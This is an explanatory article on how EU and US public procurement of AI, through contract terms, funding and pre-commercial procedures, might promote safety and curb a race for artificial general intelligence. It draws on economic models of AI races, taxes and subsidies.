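# Public procurement of AI by the European Union and the United States as a means to safety and coordination

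## How governments buy, and what a buyer can demand

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services or research by a public body under legal rules. Governments buy aircraft, medicines and office software this way, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI). Because governments buy so much, some researchers have asked whether they could buy AI in a way that makes it safer. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2021), in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, start from the complaint that there are plenty of ethical guidelines for AI but developers have little incentive to follow them. A government contract might provide that incentive. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, group procurement with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as market mechanisms that could work alongside regulation.

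How far public procurement can advance AI safety and coordination depends on how governments buy, how much they buy, and what they can write into a contract.

### The steps of a public purchase

The main European Union (EU) law on procurement, *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), defines it as the acquisition of works, supplies or services, through a public contract, from suppliers that a contracting authority has chosen. A contracting authority is the public body that runs the purchase and signs the contract. It can be a national, regional or local government, or a separate body that serves the general interest and depends on the state for most of its money or for its management. Public hospitals and universities therefore often count.

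Suppose such a hospital wants software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its staff work out what they need, and may consult the market to learn what exists. They turn this into technical specifications, publish a notice and invite tenders, which are formal offers. They judge the bidders and the offers separately. A bidder has to have no disqualifying record and enough money and skill to deliver. Its offer then has to beat the others on award criteria that the hospital announced beforehand. The winner signs the contract, and the hospital checks throughout its term whether the firm is delivering. The hospital can change or end the contract within legal limits.

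American law calls much the same sequence "acquisition". The *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, defines acquisition as starting when an agency establishes a need and continuing through contract administration. The definition covers things that have yet to be created as well as those that already exist.

Monitoring after a contract is awarded tends to be the weak part of the process. In *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024) interviewed officials and outside experts for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. They concluded that federal purchasing processes do not usually make room for continuous checks. This hardly matters when a government buys desks, but AI systems change after delivery, so a test that a system passed in March may be a poor guide to its behaviour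 in October.

### How much governments buy

Public authorities in the EU spend about €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, or 15% of the EU's economic output, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. The US federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The two figures are not directly comparable because the European total covers public bodies from national ministries to small towns, while the American one leaves out states and cities.

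The €2.6 trillion is spent by more than 250,000 authorities, which buy together in only 11% of procedures, according to the European Commission's *Public procurement* page. EU rules cover only about €600 billion of the total, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025). The rest includes contracts below the directive's thresholds. In the January 2024 text, the threshold for supplies and services was €143,000 for central government and €221,000 for most other authorities, so a town's trial of a cheap chatbot could easily fall outside the rules.

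The US federal government is closer to being a single buyer. Since 2014 the White House budget office has led an effort to make agencies buy common products and services as a single enterprise would. GAO's *Government Contracting* (2025) puts spending on these products and services, including information technology, at more than $495 billion in fiscal 2024.

AI makes up a small part of this spending. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues cite a figure of just over $2 billion in federal AI contracts for fiscal 2022. A buyer's leverage over an AI developer comes from its share of that developer's sales, and a government can spend vast sums on medicines and aircraft without being an important customer for language models.

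### Buying what exists and buying what does not

Governments mostly buy products that are already on the market. Naudé and Dimitri give the example of the US health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, which helped existing AI products to spread by agreeing to pay hospitals for using particular diagnostic algorithms. In procurement of innovation, the public body buys something not yet on the market or becomes one of its first customers. The EU has two special procedures, pre-commercial procurement and the innovation partnership, for products that still need research.

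Europe's public sector buys relatively little research and development. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* puts these purchases at €17 billion a year, about 0.6% of public purchasing, against 3% to 5% in other leading economies. The Commission published the comparison in support of its own bill, which is a reason not to rely on the exact ratio, but there would still be a gap even if the figures were off by a good deal.

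Economists usually sort government help for innovation into supply-side aid, such as grants and tax credits, which lowers a firm's research costs, and demand-side aid, which gives the firm a customer. A grant can end in a prototype that nobody uses, whereas a purchase links development to use. Naudé and Dimitri take this old argument for procurement from the economist Paul Geroski. It makes procurement attractive for AI safety, because a buyer that means to use a system has more reason to care whether it works as described than a body that only hands out grants.

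### Five things a buyer can do

A public buyer has roughly five ways to influence a supplier.

- Specify features. The hospital can require its stroke software to mark the part of the scan that set off each alert, so that a radiologist can check it.
- Choose among bidders on more than price. A city buying a translation system can award points for accuracy in the languages its residents speak.
- Pay for development. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was investing more than $2 billion in AI through a programme called AI Next when Naudé and Dimitri wrote.
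- Demand information and testing rights. A tax office can insist on running its own tests on a language model before it signs, and again after every update.
- Exclude suppliers. A defence ministry can turn away an AI company whose servers a hostile state controls.

Buyers do not always use these powers. According to the European Commission, 55% of procedures in the EU use the lowest price as the only award criterion. Buyers in these procedures can still put a safety requirement in the specifications, which every bidder must meet, but no bidder gains by exceeding it. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, not yet adopted, that would push buyers to give weight to quality. The bill would replace three directives with a single regulation, The Next Web reported in *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. Quality criteria would normally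 carry at least 30% of the weight in an award, according to the Commission, though buyers could still decide on price alone where the specifications or contract conditions secure the quality. The Act would also oblige buyers to consider risks such as espionage, cyber-attacks and dependence on foreign suppliers, and would let them exclude bidders or end contracts on those grounds.

Testing rights have a different problem, which is that they are little use if nobody at the agency knows how to inspect a model. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues recommend evaluation before the award, monitoring after it and independent audits. But they also found that agencies lack the capacity to evaluate AI vendors and end up relying on what the vendors tell them.

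Exclusion is the bluntest of the five. An excluded company can lose all of its business with a given buyer, whereas a specification only shapes one product. The buyer also loses the product, so exclusion is an awkward threat when there are few good alternatives.

### Sunk costs, and two ways to pay for them

Paying for development matters because of what economists call a sunk cost: money spent on a project that nobody can recover if the project fails. An invented example shows how it deters investment. A firm can spend €100 million to develop a system that has a one-in-four chance of working. If it works, customers will bring in €300 million. The expected return is a quarter of €300 million, or €75 million, so the firm stays out. In general, with development cost *F*, probability of success *p* and earnings on success *V*, a firm that cares only about averages invests when

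*pV* > *F*.

A cautious firm will want a wider margin than that.

If the firm could get €60 million back whenever the project failed, say by reselling the equipment, its expected return would rise to €120 million (€75 million plus three quarters of €60 million), and it would go ahead. The odds and the market would be the same as before, but less of the cost would be sunk. Research tends to have high sunk costs because a company can resell its computer chips but can't recover what it spent on months of computing for a failed model.

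Even when the project succeeds, a powerful buyer can push the price down. Once the firm has spent the €100 million, it does better to sell at any price above the cost of supply than not to sell at all. A firm that expects this may never start the project. The risk is greatest where the government is the only likely customer, which could well be true of some safety research.

Governments can fill the gap with push funding, which they pay whether or not the project succeeds, or with pull funding, which they pay only if it succeeds. In the example, a push payment of €30 million leaves the firm risking €70 million for an expected €75 million, so it invests. The firm also invests if the government promises an extra €120 million on success, because a one-in-four chance of €420 million is worth €105 million, more than the €100 million it risks. The average cost to the taxpayer is €30 million in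 both cases, since the government has a one-in-four chance of paying the €120 million.

Push and pull funding differ in who carries the risk and what officials must know in advance. With push funding, the public loses its money if the project fails, and officials have to pick a promising firm beforehand. With pull funding, the firm must find the whole €100 million itself and has a three-in-four chance of losing it, which may be more than a small company can manage. Officials do not have to pick a winner, but they must define success beforehand, precisely enough to put in a contract. That is manageable for a vaccine or a faster chip but much harder for "a safe AI system", because researchers have no agreed test for one.

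Push and pull funding only partly match supply-side and demand-side aid. A research contract is demand-side aid because it is a purchase, but it is also push funding if the government pays for the work whatever the result.

### How a purchase differs from a regulation

Unlike a regulation, which binds every firm within its scope, a contract term binds only a firm that wants the contract. A firm that refuses the term loses the sale, and it may accept that loss if the sale is small.

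AI developers can refuse a government's terms more easily than traditional arms makers can. In his doctoral thesis on the US Department of Defense, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) points out that commercial industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, whereas earlier military technologies depended on federal money. He surveyed and interviewed people who run AI companies and found that they regard the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Buyers therefore have some leverage, but each added demand reduces it.

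Even a firm that signs the contract may change less than the buyer hoped, because it can build a special version for the government and sell everyone else the old one. European law also limits what a buyer can demand. The European Commission explains that under the proposed Act, environmental and social conditions must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. If the same principle governs safety conditions, a tax office buying a chatbot can ask how the developer tested that chatbot, but would have trouble asking about an unreleased model in the developer's laboratory, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about the most advanced systems.

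One advantage of contracts is that an agency can often write them without waiting for a legislature. Another is that the agency can pay for the extra work it demands. A common objection to regulating AI is that regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology. This objection also applies to procurement, because buyers need the same understanding.

### What procurement is supposed to achieve

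In a column for GlobalDev, a blog on development research, Naudé and Dimitri name the EU and US government agencies as buyers that could take on this role. They hope such buyers would promote coordination, cooperation and transparency in AI development, and help fund the high sunk costs of research on "friendly" AI, meaning AI that serves human welfare. They also want wider public knowledge of AI and access to its tools. Transparency, cooperation and the funding of sunk research costs are concrete enough to check against contracts and programmes.

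A purchase improves transparency if it leads a developer to disclose something it would otherwise have kept to itself. The gain is larger if rival firms and outside researchers can read a test report than if only the buyer can. Funding counts only if it pays for research that firms would not have risked alone, since public money for work they would have done anyway subsidizes their shareholders. Cooperation means that developers share safety work, or race each other less, because of how a government buys. It is probably the hardest of the three to get from procurement, because governments ordinarily award contracts by making firms compete for them.

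## A proposal to use public purchasing to restrain a race for artificial general intelligence

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) use a mathematical model to study a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. They assume that the first firm or government laboratory to build one will hold a technology that could dominate the world, and they worry that developers racing for it will neglect safety. Based on the model, they propose taxing AI and using public procurement. They argue that together these policies would lower the pay-off from winning, raise the amount of research a team needs to compete, and encourage developers to cooperate. A journal published a revised version in 2020.

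### Why a race might be dangerous

The worry about skimping on safety comes from an earlier model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams have different levels of skill at building AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance that it causes a disaster for everyone. Cutting precautions therefore makes a team more likely to win but also makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

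How much teams cut safety depends on the number of teams *n*, the range of skill *μ* (each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*), and the enmity *e* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind a rival's success, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled anyone is, themselves included. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a sliver *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it runs an extra risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when gain and loss balance, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

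*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if the safety level *μ*/(*en*) is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore make disaster more likely.

Surprisingly, the danger also tends to rise as teams know more about their own and each other's skills. For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give a chance of disaster of zero when nobody knows any team's skill, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. With five teams, the chances are 60%, 67% and 67%. When skills are public, the leader needs only a large enough lead to deter the runner-up, so it takes its biggest risks when the two are close.

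There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know each other's skill than if each knows only its own.

### The contest

Armstrong and colleagues took the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri asked what determines it, since a government might then be able to change it. They used an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays its own costs and only the winner collects. If a team invests *x* and its rivals together invest *y*, its chance of building the dominant AGI is

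*p* = *a* · *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*).

The number *a* is the best chance the team could ever have, given its technology and knowledge. The number *b* measures how hard the research is. A team without rivals reaches *a* with almost no investment if *b* is zero, but may spend heavily and still fall well short if *b* is large. Each unit of investment costs *c*. The AGI is worth 1, so every sum of money in the model is a fraction of that value.

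Each team wants the best possible chance of winning, provided it does not expect to lose money. A unit of investment brings in *a*/(*b* + *x* + *y*) on average and costs *c*, so the team breaks even when total investment, its own plus its rivals', reaches

*ρ* = *a*/*c* − *b*.

Naudé and Dimitri call *ρ* the competition coefficient.

In an invented example, *a* = 0.4, *c* = 0.02 and *b* = 5, so *ρ* is 20 − 5 = 15. With no rivals, the team invests 15 at a cost of 0.30 and wins with probability 0.4 × 15/20, which is also 0.30. A rival with the same abilities but a higher unit cost of 0.025 has a *ρ* of 11. The rival stays out because it would lose money on everything it spends once total investment passes 11, and the leader is willing to continue to 15. The same reasoning applies to any number of teams, so only the one with the highest *ρ* enters, unless several tie for first place.

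### How many teams would race

From this, Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the field of competitors would never be very large. They estimated that there were no more than about half a dozen serious contenders at the time, and they found this small number reassuring.

Naudé and Dimitri's estimate of the number of competitors has held up well. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety commitments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, but the accord is American and leaves out Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Tencent, so the true number is probably a little higher. Of the companies Naudé and Dimitri pointed to, Amazon, IBM and Google, which dominated American patent applications in machine learning,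 only Google is on the 2026 list.

In the model, however, only one team enters unless there is an exact tie, whereas in 2026 several are plainly racing. One possible explanation, found in the paper itself, is that companies may care more about profit than about winning. In the example, a leader that maximised profit would invest only 5 if it were alone, which leaves room for the rival, whose limit is 11. In equilibrium the leader invests 3.2 and the rival 7.8, so the less efficient company makes most of the investment.

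Whether coordination would help depends on which of these motives is closer to the truth. A leader that only wants to win invests 15 with or without rivals, so removing every rival would not slow development. If the leader wants profit, the chance that somebody builds the AGI is about 0.28 with the rival in the race and 0.20 without it, so discouraging the rival makes sense. But the paper gives the profit case less prominence and doesn't connect it to its argument for coordination.

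In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even six teams face a high risk of disaster, between 67% and 72% with the same skill range and enmity as before. Gan models laboratories that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, where each laboratory's research adds to a danger they all share. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These levels are illustrative because he calibrated the model to an assumed 75% for three. Still, the danger in this scenario is close to its highest level with only three competitors, and there have been more than three in the real field for some time.

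### A second prize and a tax

Naudé and Dimitri then add a second prize, a reward for an advanced AI system that falls short of a dominant AGI. Let it be worth *α* = 0.5, half as much as the AGI, and let the ceiling on the team's chance of ending up with it be *d* = 0.5. The same research leads to both outcomes, so the second prize simply adds *αd*, or 0.25, to what the team can hope to earn. Its competition coefficient becomes

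(0.4 + 0.25)/0.02 − 5 = 27.5.

The leader now invests 27.5 instead of 15. Its chance of building the dominant AGI goes up from 0.30 to 0.4 × 27.5/32.5, or about 0.34. (The formula that the paper gives for this chance yields 0.55, which cannot be right, because the ceiling is 0.4. The 0.55 is really the team's expected winnings from the two prizes together.)

A second prize can even start a race that would not otherwise happen. If *a* were only 0.08, an AGI would be too unlikely to be worth pursuing, and nobody would enter without a second prize. With the same second prize as before, a team would enter and have about a 6% chance of building an AGI in the process.

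A tax on the winner's earnings from an AGI reduces investment instead. At a rate of 50%, the example team invests 5 and its chance of success falls to 0.20. At 75%, it gives up. The tax exactly cancels the second prize when it takes as much from the main prize as the second prize adds, which requires a rate of *αd*/*a* = 0.25/0.4, or 62.5%. Investment then returns to 15 and the chance of an AGI to 0.30.

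Naudé and Dimitri suggest a variable tax rate of *t* = 1 − *f*, where *f* is the government's score for how friendly the AGI is, from 0 for the most undesirable to 1 for the most desirable.

### The case for procurement

In practice, the government would offer the second prize by buying advanced AI that stops short of AGI, which would let it insist on constraints. Drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, Naudé and Dimitri mention limits built into the system, such as reduced autonomy or a ban on having goals of its own. They also mention limits on its interactions with people, such as first creating it in a virtual world with no direct contact with the real one. Chalmers thought this last precaution might be impossible to guarantee.

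They also expect procurement to coordinate the search for an AGI and so avoid excess competition. They cite the EU's pre-commercial procurement and innovation partnerships, and stress that an innovation partnership encourages the public buyer and its chosen firms to collaborate. But it does not oblige those firms to share anything with one another, and companies outside the contract can go on racing.

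In their most ambitious argument, Naudé and Dimitri treat AGI as an unusual public good, because one successful effort is enough to supply it and every country can then benefit. They conclude that a coalition of governments such as the EU should drive the work instead of leaving it to the technology industry. They accept that this would in essence mean nationalising AGI, but they see advantages in that, because it might reduce misuse and keep private monopolies from capturing all the gains. That may be true, but their contest model gives no reason to prefer public ownership, since who owns a team makes no difference in it. Running an AGI project is also very different from buying software for a hospital.

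### Putting safety into the contest

Only some of the benefits that Naudé and Dimitri promise come from procurement. The tax lowers the pay-off, and the second prize brings the extra research. That research is also what makes an AGI more likely, as they acknowledge when they write that the second prize makes public control more urgent. The cooperation comes from outside their model.

The paper also predicts that a second prize would improve the quality of the research, but its model of the contest has no variable for quality or safety, so a euro spent on testing counts the same as a euro spent on speed. The second prize also doesn't reliably reduce the number of competitors. The paper claims both that it would bring in more and that it might leave fewer, and in the version of the contest with a clear leader, a single team enters with or without a second prize.

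Safety is not hard to add, though, and it makes the proposal look a good deal better. Suppose two teams compete that are identical except that one works carefully, which raises its unit cost from 0.02 to 0.025. Suppose also that an AGI built by the careless team ends in disaster half the time, and one built by the careful team a tenth of the time. These numbers are invented, but as in the original contest, only the team with the higher coefficient enters.

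| Policy | Team that enters | Investment | Chance of AGI | Chance of a disastrous AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careless | 15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Second prize for any team | Careless | 27.5 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 50% tax on any AGI | Careless | 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second prize only after a safety check | Careful | 21 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 50% tax on a careless AGI only | Careful | 11 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

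With no policy, the careless team's coefficient is 15 and the careful team's is 11, so the careful team stays out. A second prize open to anyone raises these to 27.5 and 21, which still favors carelessness. But if the government pays only for a system that passes a safety check, the careless team's coefficient returns to 15 while the careful team's stays at 21, so the careful team enters. The chance of a disastrous AGI then falls by almost four fifths, even though the race speeds up slightly.

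The graded tax does just as well in the table, and it also slows the race. But a government can tax a dangerous AGI only after somebody has built it, when the tax may come too late to prevent harm, whereas a buyer can test a less capable system before paying for it. This difference in timing is a better argument for procurement than the ones in the paper.

The prize's effect depends on the safety check, however. If the careless team can pass it with probability *q*, its coefficient is 15 + 12.5*q*, which exceeds the careful team's 21 once *q* is above 0.48. A prize with a check that careless developers pass half the time is therefore worse than no prize, because public money then speeds up careless work. For agencies that take a vendor's word for how its system behaves, *q* may well be above that threshold.

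The second prize also has to be very large. In the example, it can offset safety work that raises a team's costs by up to 62.5%, but only because it is worth half as much as an AGI. If an AGI is worth $1 trillion to its owner, the second prize is $500 billion, nearly two thirds of what the US federal government commits to all contracts in a year. A $10 billion prize would offset safety work that raises costs by up to 1.25%. It would also barely speed up the race, so a realistic purchase is both less dangerous and less useful than the example suggests.

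The contest is unfair to the proposal in one respect, because it assumes that the same investment produces both the AGI and the lesser system, so a team can't shift its effort from the first to the second. Real developers have some choice about what to build, and a large, dependable market for narrower systems might draw some of them away from AGI. If it did, the second prize would slow the race. Estimating how many would switch requires evidence about real developers, which the contest doesn't provide.

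### Openness about safety and openness about capability

Transparency is one of the main things the two economists want from procurement, yet they build on a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams' knowledge of one another usually raises the danger. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the teams in the model learn about one another's skill at building AI and never see the results of a rival's safety tests. The warning therefore applies to a contract that obliges a developer to reveal how close it is to an AGI, but not to one that obliges it to disclose how it tested a system.

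Even there, the warning may not apply widely. In the original model, the team with the slightest lead is certain to win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck affect the outcome. When capabilities become public, teams ease off if they discover they are far apart but cut corners on safety if they discover they are level. Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When a small lead matters less, public knowledge is often safer.

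Openness about capability may also help rivals to restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the firms are in danger whenever their capabilities exceed what is safe. Equally capable firms can both pause if they are not too far past that level, but beyond a certain point they race. Hidden capabilities make such pauses harder to sustain, as Gan notes in his summary of their work. A firm that cannot see whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop itself.

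Publishing the research itself is a further step. If every laboratory released all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, releases come late, laboratories keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

Openness about safety can also reveal a developer's capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders and also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model with this ability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses this episode to introduce a model of the problem, but notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

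In the model, a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a danger decides whether to publish it, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they withhold evidence more often. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it otherwise would. But if dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress, some warnings will still lead the rival to speed up.

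A government that pays for such warnings gets more of them, but each one is also more likely to make the rival speed up. Over part of the range that Ding studies, doubling a laboratory's total reward for reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that any given warning makes the rival accelerate, so warnings cause acceleration four times as often. If a laboratory's only reason to report is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always lower the expected risk. Payment removes that guarantee, though a modest payment can still be worthwhile when the laboratory has little of its own to lose from an accident.

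Ding finds that using a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce the acceleration that each public warning provokes. This suggests that a public buyer should send detailed test results to the agency and to whoever has to fix the problem, but publish less. Outside researchers would then learn less, so a contract designed to avoid provoking rivals will do less for public transparency.

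### What later models find about subsidies

A purchase that pays for development is partly a subsidy, and economists have since studied subsidies in AI races in more detail. Unlike the 2018 contest, the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets each developer choose how to divide the computing power it buys between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. A parameter *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

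Cheaper computing power for everyone can help or hurt, depending on *θ*. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, it helps when *θ* is below 1 and hurts when *θ* is above 1. A developer that doubles its computing power for both improves its odds of avoiding disaster by about 19% when *θ* is 0.5, and worsens them by about 16% when *θ* is 1.5. Nobody knows *θ* for the systems that matter most, which is a serious difficulty for any policy of providing cheap computing power meant to make AI safer.

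A very large subsidy to a single developer pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards certainty, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer is free to be careful. A small subsidy can reduce that chance. Jensen and colleagues also find that helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers safety, in some cases because the rivals take fewer precautions to keep up.

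These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are observed patterns, not proven theorems. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that the winner's reward is fixed. A company that gains from having a better system sooner, even without a race, would not relax in the same way. The warning about small subsidies is still a concern for procurement, because ordinary government contracts are much more likely to be small than very large.

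Jensen and colleagues also summarise a 2021 study by The Anh Han and co-authors, which compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes could hold back useful innovation. This is a reason to prefer paying for safety, provided the government can recognise it.

The effect of public purchasing also depends on who receives the money. In Gan's model, the value of the industry consists of a prize for the winner and a stake that every laboratory keeps if no catastrophe happens. When the winner's prize makes up a quarter of the total, racing laboratories devote about 8% of their computing power to capability research. They devote 50% when it makes up half, and the maximum of 95% when it makes up three quarters. A larger stake for everyone has the opposite effect because less of the value depends on winning. So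 a dependable contract for every laboratory that meets a safety standard might ease a race, while a big contract for the front-runner, the kind governments are used to awarding, would intensify it.

Paying for safety work also achieves less without a limit on speed. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same 25% share and a common limit on capability research, the chance is 4%.

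Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. They include consolidation and the entry of a cautious public competitor among the policies that can help in some circumstances. This is the closest the later literature comes to supporting the kind of government-led project that Naudé and Dimitri had in mind.

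The procurement proposal has drawn few direct replies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the proposal paper in a list of race models but addresses a different question, whether the computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Emery and colleagues credit the proposal paper with showing that taxes and procurement can reduce risk, but add in a footnote that such mechanisms assume a single state will be home to the technology.

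Suppose that in the original contest the leader, with *ρ* = 15, is American and the rival, with *ρ* = 11, is abroad. A 50% American tax cuts the leader's coefficient to 5. The foreign rival, which had stayed out, now enters and invests 11, and its chance of building the AGI is about 0.28. The tax has hardly lowered the chance of an AGI, and any AGI would now be built in a country where the American government has no say over its safety. The two economists recognise that taxation would ultimately need global coordination, although they thought this was perhaps not urgent while a handful of countries did most of the research.

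This objection applies less to procurement than to a tax, because a contract can make safe work more profitable without making a domestic company less competitive. What the contract should contain is a separate question. Jensen and colleagues mentioned giving developers cheaper computing power in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety, but left the idea to future research. Naudé and Dimitri also left the design of procurement for later, and in 2021 they published a model of the contract itself.

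## European Union procedures for buying research before a product exists

Naudé and Dimitri based their contract model on pre-commercial procurement, an EU procedure in which a public body buys only research and development, and any finished product is bought through a later tender. The procedure dates from the European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007), a policy paper about how little research Europe's public bodies were buying. American public bodies spent $50 billion a year on research, 20 times as much as European ones. Most of the difference was in defence and space, but the Americans also spent four times as much in other fields, such as health and energy.

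The policy paper relied on an existing exemption rather than creating new law. EU procurement directives cover research services only when the buyer keeps all the benefits for itself and pays the whole cost. The directives therefore do not apply when a buyer shares the results with its suppliers, although the buyer must still treat bidders openly and equally.

### From an idea to a small test series

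Suppose a group of hospitals wants software that predicts which stroke patients will get worse overnight, and nobody sells it. The hospitals begin with a market consultation, holding open meetings where they explain the problem to firms and researchers and find out how far existing products fall short. Adapting an existing product does not legally count as research and development, so if an adapted product would do, the hospitals have to buy it through ordinary procurement.

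Otherwise they publish a call that describes the problem and leaves the solution to the bidders. A single call covers all the research. The European Commission's *Example of a possible approach for procuring R&D services applying risk-benefit sharing* (2007), a staff document issued with the policy paper, divides this research into three phases. In the design phase, each firm checks whether its idea is feasible and delivers a first design with an estimate of costs and benefits. In the prototype phase, the firms build a working version and demonstrate how well it meets the requirements. In the last phase, the firms produce a small test series, in this case by installing the software on a few wards, and the hospitals compare the versions in daily use.

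The hospitals drop the weaker firms after the design and prototype phases but should keep at least two until the end, so that they never depend on a single supplier. The staff document suggests using the usual success rate to decide how many firms to start with. If 40% of such projects succeed, two out of five firms will succeed on average. But if the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least two of the five succeed is only 66%. Starting with eight firms raises it to 89%.

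Funding several competing firms costs more than funding one. In a hypothetical programme where a design costs €100,000, a prototype €400,000 and a test series €1 million, funding a single firm through all three stages would cost €1.5 million. Funding five designs, three prototypes and two test series would cost €3.7 million. The Commission accepts that competition may be more expensive in the short run, but expects better value and a higher success rate to offset this.

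### Sharing the risk and the results

Each firm offers a fixed price. The hospitals pay for the planned work even if the research fails, and the firm covers any overrun. This is push funding with a limit on what the public can lose.

The firms normally keep the intellectual property in what they invent. In return the hospitals can use the results without paying for a licence, and can require the firms to license them to other suppliers on fair terms. The staff document also suggests a clause that returns the rights to the buyer if a firm does nothing with them within a set period.

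When a firm keeps the right to sell its invention to others, the public buyer has to pay less, by the value of that right. For example, if a firm would charge a group of hospitals €1 million to develop a prototype exclusively for them, and the right to sell it to others is worth €300,000, the hospitals should pay €700,000 if the firm keeps that right. If they paid the full €1 million, the extra €300,000 would normally count as state aid, which is public money that favours one company over its competitors, and the Commission would have to assess it.

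The Commission thought that Europe's public buyers insisted on exclusive rights too often. They pay a high price for these rights and seldom use them, while the firm loses its reason to develop the product further. Its policy paper makes an exception where the buyer needs secrecy or is the only interested customer. Some AI safety research could meet both conditions, for example tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Naudé and Dimitri go further and suggest that a public body might keep the rights to some AI systems, and compensate the firms, to control how the systems spread and who updates them.

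According to the policy paper, the buyer is also expected to publish the research results and contribute to technical standards. This is probably the most useful part of the procedure for making AI development more transparent, because rival firms and outside researchers could read findings that a company might otherwise have kept to itself. How much they could read would depend on the contract.

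### A separate sale or a promised one

When the test series ends, the hospitals know which versions work but have only a few test copies. To equip every ward, they have to hold a new tender. The firms that did the research have a head start, but any other firm can enter too, and one of them may have developed something better in the meantime.

The innovation partnership, which the European Parliament and Council introduced in Article 31 of the 2014 directive, covers both the research and the later purchase in one contract. A buyer can use it only when no product on the market meets its need. The buyer chooses one or several partners by the best ratio of quality to price, sets intermediate targets and pays in instalments. After each phase it can end the partnership or drop a partner, if it announced this possibility at the start. It buys the resulting product if the product reaches the agreed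 performance and stays within the agreed maximum cost.

For a firm facing high sunk costs, a promised sale is a better reason to take part than a chance to bid. But the buyer takes on more risk, because it chooses its future supplier before anyone knows whose technology will be best. According to the Public Buyers Community (2025), a European Commission platform for procurement staff, the innovation partnership suits an innovation better the closer it is to the market. Buyers should also consider whether the innovation needs a secured market.

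### Competition and cooperation

Pre-commercial procurement makes firms compete at every phase, whereas an innovation partnership ties the buyer closely to its suppliers. Naudé and Dimitri suggest that a public body could also get AI developers to cooperate with one another by using its call to require that firms work together and with research organisations. If the competitive format hinders this, they would switch to an innovation partnership.

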